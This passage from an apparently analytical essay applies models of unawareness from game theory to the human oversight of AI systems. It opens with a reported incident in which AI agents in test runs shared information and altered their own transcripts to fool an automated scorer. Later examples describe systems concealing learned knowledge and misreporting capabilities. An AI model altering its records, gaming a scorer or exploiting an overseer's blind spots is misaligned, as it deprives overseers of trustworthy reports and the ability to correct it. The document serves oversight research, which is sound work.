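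The agents' transcripts recorded most of what they did, and METR's investigators later read about it there, so in one sense this acquisition wasn't covert. But in these models, information in a log that nobody has time to read still counts as hidden from the overseer. The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. They twice returned to OpenAI for more data and revised their findings substantially. Until their last visit, they thought a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of some project, when it was an agent's name.

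The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, since in about 7% of those METR examined, agents had made the record differ from what they had done. The alterations METR found were small trials, and whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR can't rule out that it missed larger ones. An overseer who relies on logs to make acquisition overt therefore has to keep the logs where the system can't change them.

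This incident shows that overseers should assign a probability above zero to test runs communicating. It doesn't show how often they do, because it involved one company's set-up, hacking tasks that some agents couldn't complete honestly, and an internal model that METR describes as highly persistent. If an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that her test runs can share what they learn, she can add that to her model, much as Dye added the chance that a manager knows nothing. However, she can only do this for channels she has thought of.

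## Overseers who cannot conceive of what the system has learned

An overseer can't assign a probability to something she has never thought of. Suppose an AI system transfers a company's records to a new server each night if an engineer approves. Under her rules, she refuses if the disk is full or the network is down. A successful transfer scores 1, and a failed one scores −9 because it corrupts the records. The engineer has never considered the servers' clocks, but after thousands of runs the system has learned that transfers also fail when the two clocks disagree, which happens on 20% of nights.

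On a night when the disk and the network are fine, she is sure the transfer will succeed, so she values it at 1 and approves it. It is actually worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average.

### Unlikely and unthought-of

Economists call the engineer's condition unawareness, which Schipper (2014) describes in *Awareness* as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. It differs from thinking that the clocks are unlikely to disagree. Suppose a colleague puts the chance that they disagree at 5%. He values the transfer at 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so he approves it too. But he would give up as much as 0.45 to have someone check the clocks first, because he would then expect 0.95. The engineer would give up nothing for that check. If a transfer fails while the disk and network are fine, he blames the clocks immediately. Her model gives that failure probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require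 dividing by zero, and she can't use it to update her beliefs.

Unawareness also differs from assigning zero probability to the clocks disagreeing. Someone who does that is certain that the clocks agree, while the engineer has no opinion about them. Most models therefore assume that anyone who is aware of a possibility is also aware of its negation.

Asking a person about a possibility makes her aware of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS because she hadn't foreseen it. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

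The word "unaware" has a different meaning in the off-switch literature. Garber and colleagues' "A-unaware" human infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask, but she can still conceive of every state.

### Why standard models rule it out

Dekel and colleagues proved that the usual models, with one set of states for everybody, have no room for unawareness. They assume three things about a person who is unaware of an event:

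1. She doesn't know that the event has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
3. She is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add that people know whatever is true in every state. These assumptions contradict each other if anyone is unaware of anything:

1. Suppose the engineer is unaware that the clocks might disagree. Call this fact about her B. By the third assumption, she is also unaware of B.
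2. By the first assumption, applied to B, she doesn't know that she doesn't know B.
3. By the second assumption, there is no state in which she knows B. "She doesn't know B" is therefore true in every state.
4. She knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know B. This contradicts step 2.

Weakening the extra assumption doesn't help much. Suppose instead that people know whatever follows from what they know. Anything the engineer knew would imply the facts that are true in every state, so she would know those too. She must therefore know nothing. An even weaker assumption is that someone who has a possibility in mind knows obvious truths about it, such as that the clocks disagree if they disagree. Dekel and colleagues show that, under this assumption, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

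They say the problem arises because each state in these models is both the modeller's and the engineer's description of how the world might be. Every state specifies whether the clocks disagree, so the engineer can't consider any state possible without thinking about whether they do. Modellers usually represent an overseer's uncertainty about what a system has seen by adding more states, but that does not solve this problem.

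An earlier approach treated unawareness as a failure to draw conclusions. Dekel and colleagues illustrate it with Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. A dog barks if a man breaks in, a cat howls if a strange dog does, and silence means nobody came. Watson doesn't think about what silence means. On a quiet night he doesn't know that a man broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But in this model he is aware of his own unawareness, which violates the third assumption.

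Some later authors dispute how much the theorem rules out. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent at least two of them. Holliday's *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids the theorem by weakening its first assumption. Holliday also warns against defining unawareness of something as not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it. An investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable meets that definition, yet he is thinking about its profits. His overconfidence may still come from unawareness of something else, such as a sophisticated type of fraud.

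### A smaller vocabulary for the overseer

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single set of states with a family of sets, each with its own vocabulary. The engineer's case involves three facts: whether the disk is full, whether the network is down and whether the clocks disagree. The family has one set of states for each selection of these facts. The richest set has eight states, because each fact can be true or false, and the poorest has a single state that describes nothing. Of the 27 states in the family, nine have the clocks disagreeing, nine have them agreeing and nine don't describe the clocks.

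Each state has poorer versions, which leave out some of its facts. Suppose the disk has space, the network is up and the clocks disagree. After her checks, the engineer considers only one state possible, the poorer version "the disk has space and the network is up". Both things she knows are true. But her state leaves out the clocks, so she doesn't know that they disagree and doesn't know that she doesn't know. The system represents all three facts.

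All three of Dekel and colleagues' assumptions hold in this model. "She doesn't know B" is now true only in the 18 states whose descriptions include the clocks. Because it is no longer true in every state, she doesn't have to know it, and the contradiction disappears.

In this model, people can miss facts but can't hold false beliefs. The engineer's certainty that the transfer will succeed is a false belief, so to fit the model she would have to admit that it might fail even with the disk and network in order. After a failure she might also invent a cause, such as a brief network outage that nobody recorded. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, Foo and Schipper (2026) discuss players who similarly invent past events to explain how they reached their position, and need an extra condition to rule this out.

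Heifetz and colleagues use their model to explain a trade that couldn't happen in a standard model where nobody knows anything false. A firm is worth 100. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower this by 10, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by 10. Neither is aware of the possibility that the other has in mind. At a price of 100, the owner thinks he is selling something worth 90 or 100, and the buyer thinks she is getting something worth 100 or 110. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, and both expect to gain. An overseer and a system could likewise agree openly on a plan, each for reasons that the other has never considered.

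### A separate version of the game for each player

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) studies players who are unaware of some available moves. In its main example, player A can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or continue and let player B choose between two moves. The first gives A 0 and B 2. B would choose the second, which is better for A than stopping, but if A is unaware of it, she stops. Similarly, an overseer who is unaware that a system can repair a fault may shut it down needlessly, so unawareness can make overseers too cautious as well as too trusting.

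Halpern and Rêgo describe such a game once as the modeller sees it and once for each version that some player might believe in. A player has a separate strategy for each version she might believe in. In equilibrium, each strategy is a best response within its own version. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has an equilibrium.

Players can also be unsure what others are aware of. Suppose A knows about B's second move, which would give her 2, but thinks B is unaware of it with probability p. Her expected payoff from continuing is then 2(1 − p), which exceeds the 1 she gets from stopping only if p is below 1/2. Awareness can also change during play, because B may learn from A's move about something he could do. Similarly, a system might learn that a particular exploit exists from a rule against it.

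*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) applies a similar idea to influence diagrams, the graphs that Friedl and colleagues used to describe a system's training. Each party has its own diagram of the game, beliefs about the other's diagram, and so on.

In the paper's example, a human tests whether an AI reports its ability honestly. Its ability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and both can see which it is. Deploying an honest AI is worth 1 to the human, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying is worth 0. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. If it understood the game, it would report honestly, she would deploy it, and both would get 1.

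But the AI believes this is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only its report and wants to deploy only weak systems, so it always reports low ability. When its ability is high, the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy the AI. The AI averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human averages 0.9.

A common prior can't produce these beliefs, because it would have to give the true game a probability of zero. Nash equilibrium is also unsuitable here, because it allows the AI to expect the human to act randomly in the game it believes they are playing, even though a rational human in that game would always deploy it. Foxabbott and colleagues instead give each party a finite chain of beliefs about beliefs, and work out the best responses starting from the end of the chain. The AI in this example is mistaken rather than unaware, since it could have considered an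 honesty test and dismissed it.

### Contracts that leave something out

One party can benefit from another's unawareness. Suppose the engineer buys the transfer service from a vendor. She would pay up to 1 for each transfer, because she thinks transfers always work once she has made her checks. If the vendor told her about the clocks and nobody could check or fix them, she would pay nothing, so the vendor gains by leaving her unaware. If the vendor had discovered a benefit that she hadn't thought of, it would gain by telling her. A system trained to win her approval could have the same incentives.

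The vendor can stay silent more safely than the agents in the disclosure models, because the engineer doesn't notice that it has said nothing about clocks. The overseer in those models knew what the agents might be withholding and could treat silence as bad news. Foo and Schipper list several applications of games with unawareness to such problems. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper have studied how unawareness stops unravelling, Filiz-Ozbay has studied disclosure before insurance contracts, and Francetich and Schipper have studied when an agent would make a principal more aware before the principal screens it.

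*Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) describes a buyer who has some idea of what she doesn't know. She has read about quantum computers and wants one kind but not another, although she can't say how they differ. If she knows that the seller understands the difference, she can refuse to buy until he explains it. If she doesn't know what he understands, he says nothing, and she can't write a contract for the right kind because she can't describe it. A buyer who understood both kinds and was only unsure which one she was getting could make the sale conditional on the kind.

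The buyer may be able to use a proxy. If she knows that one company sells exactly the kind of computer she doesn't want, her contract can let her return any computer of the type that company sells. The engineer could demand compensation for any failure like last Tuesday's without knowing what caused it, if someone could tell which failures were alike. Halpern and Piermont add that laws against strategic concealment can help by giving unaware buyers a remedy afterwards.

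### Concepts that people lack

The clocks are an easy case, because the engineer would understand the problem as soon as someone mentioned it. A system might instead predict failures from a combination of load, timing and file order that no engineer has a word for.

Halpern and Piermont define a concept as a combination of properties, and allow a person to have the concept without knowing those properties. An overseer could be in this position if researchers found a feature inside the system, which they called T, that was active before most failures. She could refuse transfers whenever T was active, and reason about T from its known effects. But she would have little basis for predicting whether T would still precede most failures after the company changed its servers.

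Honesty wouldn't be enough to close this gap. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. In its model, each question names one variable and asks for its value, so an overseer can't ask about a variable she has no name for. She could ask what else might go wrong, but the system would then have to choose what to mention and find a way to put it in her terms.

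An overseer may know facts that imply the answer to a question she cannot conceive of. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but Holliday points out that someone can understand the claim that two players will play a Nash equilibrium without having the concept of a correlated equilibrium.

Heifetz and colleagues' family of state sets can include people with different vocabularies, such as the owner and the buyer, but it always contains a richer vocabulary that covers both. A modeller can easily write down this richer vocabulary for lawsuits and innovations. Doing so for a person and a neural network is much harder, because the modeller is also a person.

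### Searching for unknown actions

Someone who suspects her list is incomplete can look for what is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses actions and earns rewards, but may not know every action available. She can spend a turn exploring, which sometimes reveals a new action.

Let D(t) be the probability that her t-th attempt to find a hidden action succeeds if one action is still hidden and all her earlier attempts have failed. If the sum D(1) + D(2) + … is infinite, she can learn to act almost optimally with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this when the hidden action would improve on the ones she knows.

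The chance that she finds nothing in t attempts is (1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t)), and this shrinks to zero only if the sum is infinite:

| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Attempts for a 99% chance of discovery | Attempts for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 459 | 688 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 99 | 999 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, the chance of finding nothing is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which falls toward 1/2 as t grows, so even an endless search would find nothing half the time.

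Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as a case where the search works. Rounding the control settings leaves a finite list of possibilities, so each random trial has the same chance of success. People who test an AI system for dangerous behaviour are in the same position if they sample at random from a finite list of inputs. The search may not work for them if they try their best ideas first and each later idea is less promising than the last.

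A long search that finds nothing may also be weak evidence that nothing is hidden. In another of the paper's examples, the chance of finding nothing in t attempts is j/(t + j) when j actions are hidden. After 100 attempts, that chance is about 1% if one action is hidden and 90% if 900 are. A searcher can still learn to act almost optimally, but only if they know an upper limit on the number of actions. The example departs from the paper's usual assumption that actions are easier to find when more are hidden, but it might suit a system with many unwanted behaviours, all well hidden.

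### Acting on the suspicion that something is missing

Under Dekel and colleagues' second assumption, a person cannot know which particular event she is unaware of, though she can still know that there is one. Halpern and Rêgo represent this knowledge by adding a placeholder move to a player's version of the game, along with her best guess at its payoff. Chess programs similarly estimate the value of a position when they can't search any further.

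*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) adds this kind of suspicion to causal models. In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, which would give him a payoff of −1 instead of −2. People breed cobras to collect the bounty, many escape, and his payoff is −5. He hadn't thought of breeding, but the result contradicts his model, so he revises the model and withdraws the bounty.

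A mistaken model can also last forever. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun wouldn't rise without it. They never skip the ritual, so every sunrise fits their belief.

To represent someone who suspects that her model is incomplete, Halpern and colleagues use two more quantities. One is ξ, the probability she gives to an action producing a result that her model can't explain. The other is v*, her guess at how good or bad such a surprise would be. The action is then worth

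ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value according to her current model).

Their full version also counts the value of later decisions, which this example leaves out. Suppose the governor thinks that a surprise would be worth −5 and that only the bounty could cause one. He should then offer the bounty only if ξ is below 1/4. If he thinks a surprise would be worth −1 or more, he should offer the bounty no matter how likely a surprise is.

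People's existing beliefs can deter them from exploring. The tribe values a morning with the ritual at 9 and a morning without it at 0. If its members thought they had a 10% chance of learning something unforeseen by skipping the ritual, they would skip it only if the lesson were worth more than 90. Halpern and colleagues note that the prospect of a surprise becomes attractive only when the known options are poor.

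The same calculation can help the engineer. If she thinks a transfer has a probability ξ of failing for a reason outside her rules, its value is (1 − ξ) − 9ξ, so she should approve it only if ξ is below 10%. If 3 of the last 20 transfers had failed with the disk and network in order, 15% would be a reasonable estimate of ξ, and she should stop approving them. Alternatively, she could keep a backup that reduced the loss from any failure to 1. She would then estimate a transfer's value at 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and could approve it without knowing why transfers fail.

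A general precaution usually does less than a specific one. With the true failure rate of 20%, transfers average 0.6 with the backup and would average 0.8 if she checked the clocks and refused when they disagreed, but her suspicion gives her no reason to check the clocks in particular. Her estimate of ξ also comes from failures that have already happened, so it would be little help against a system that had covertly learned something and not yet acted on it.
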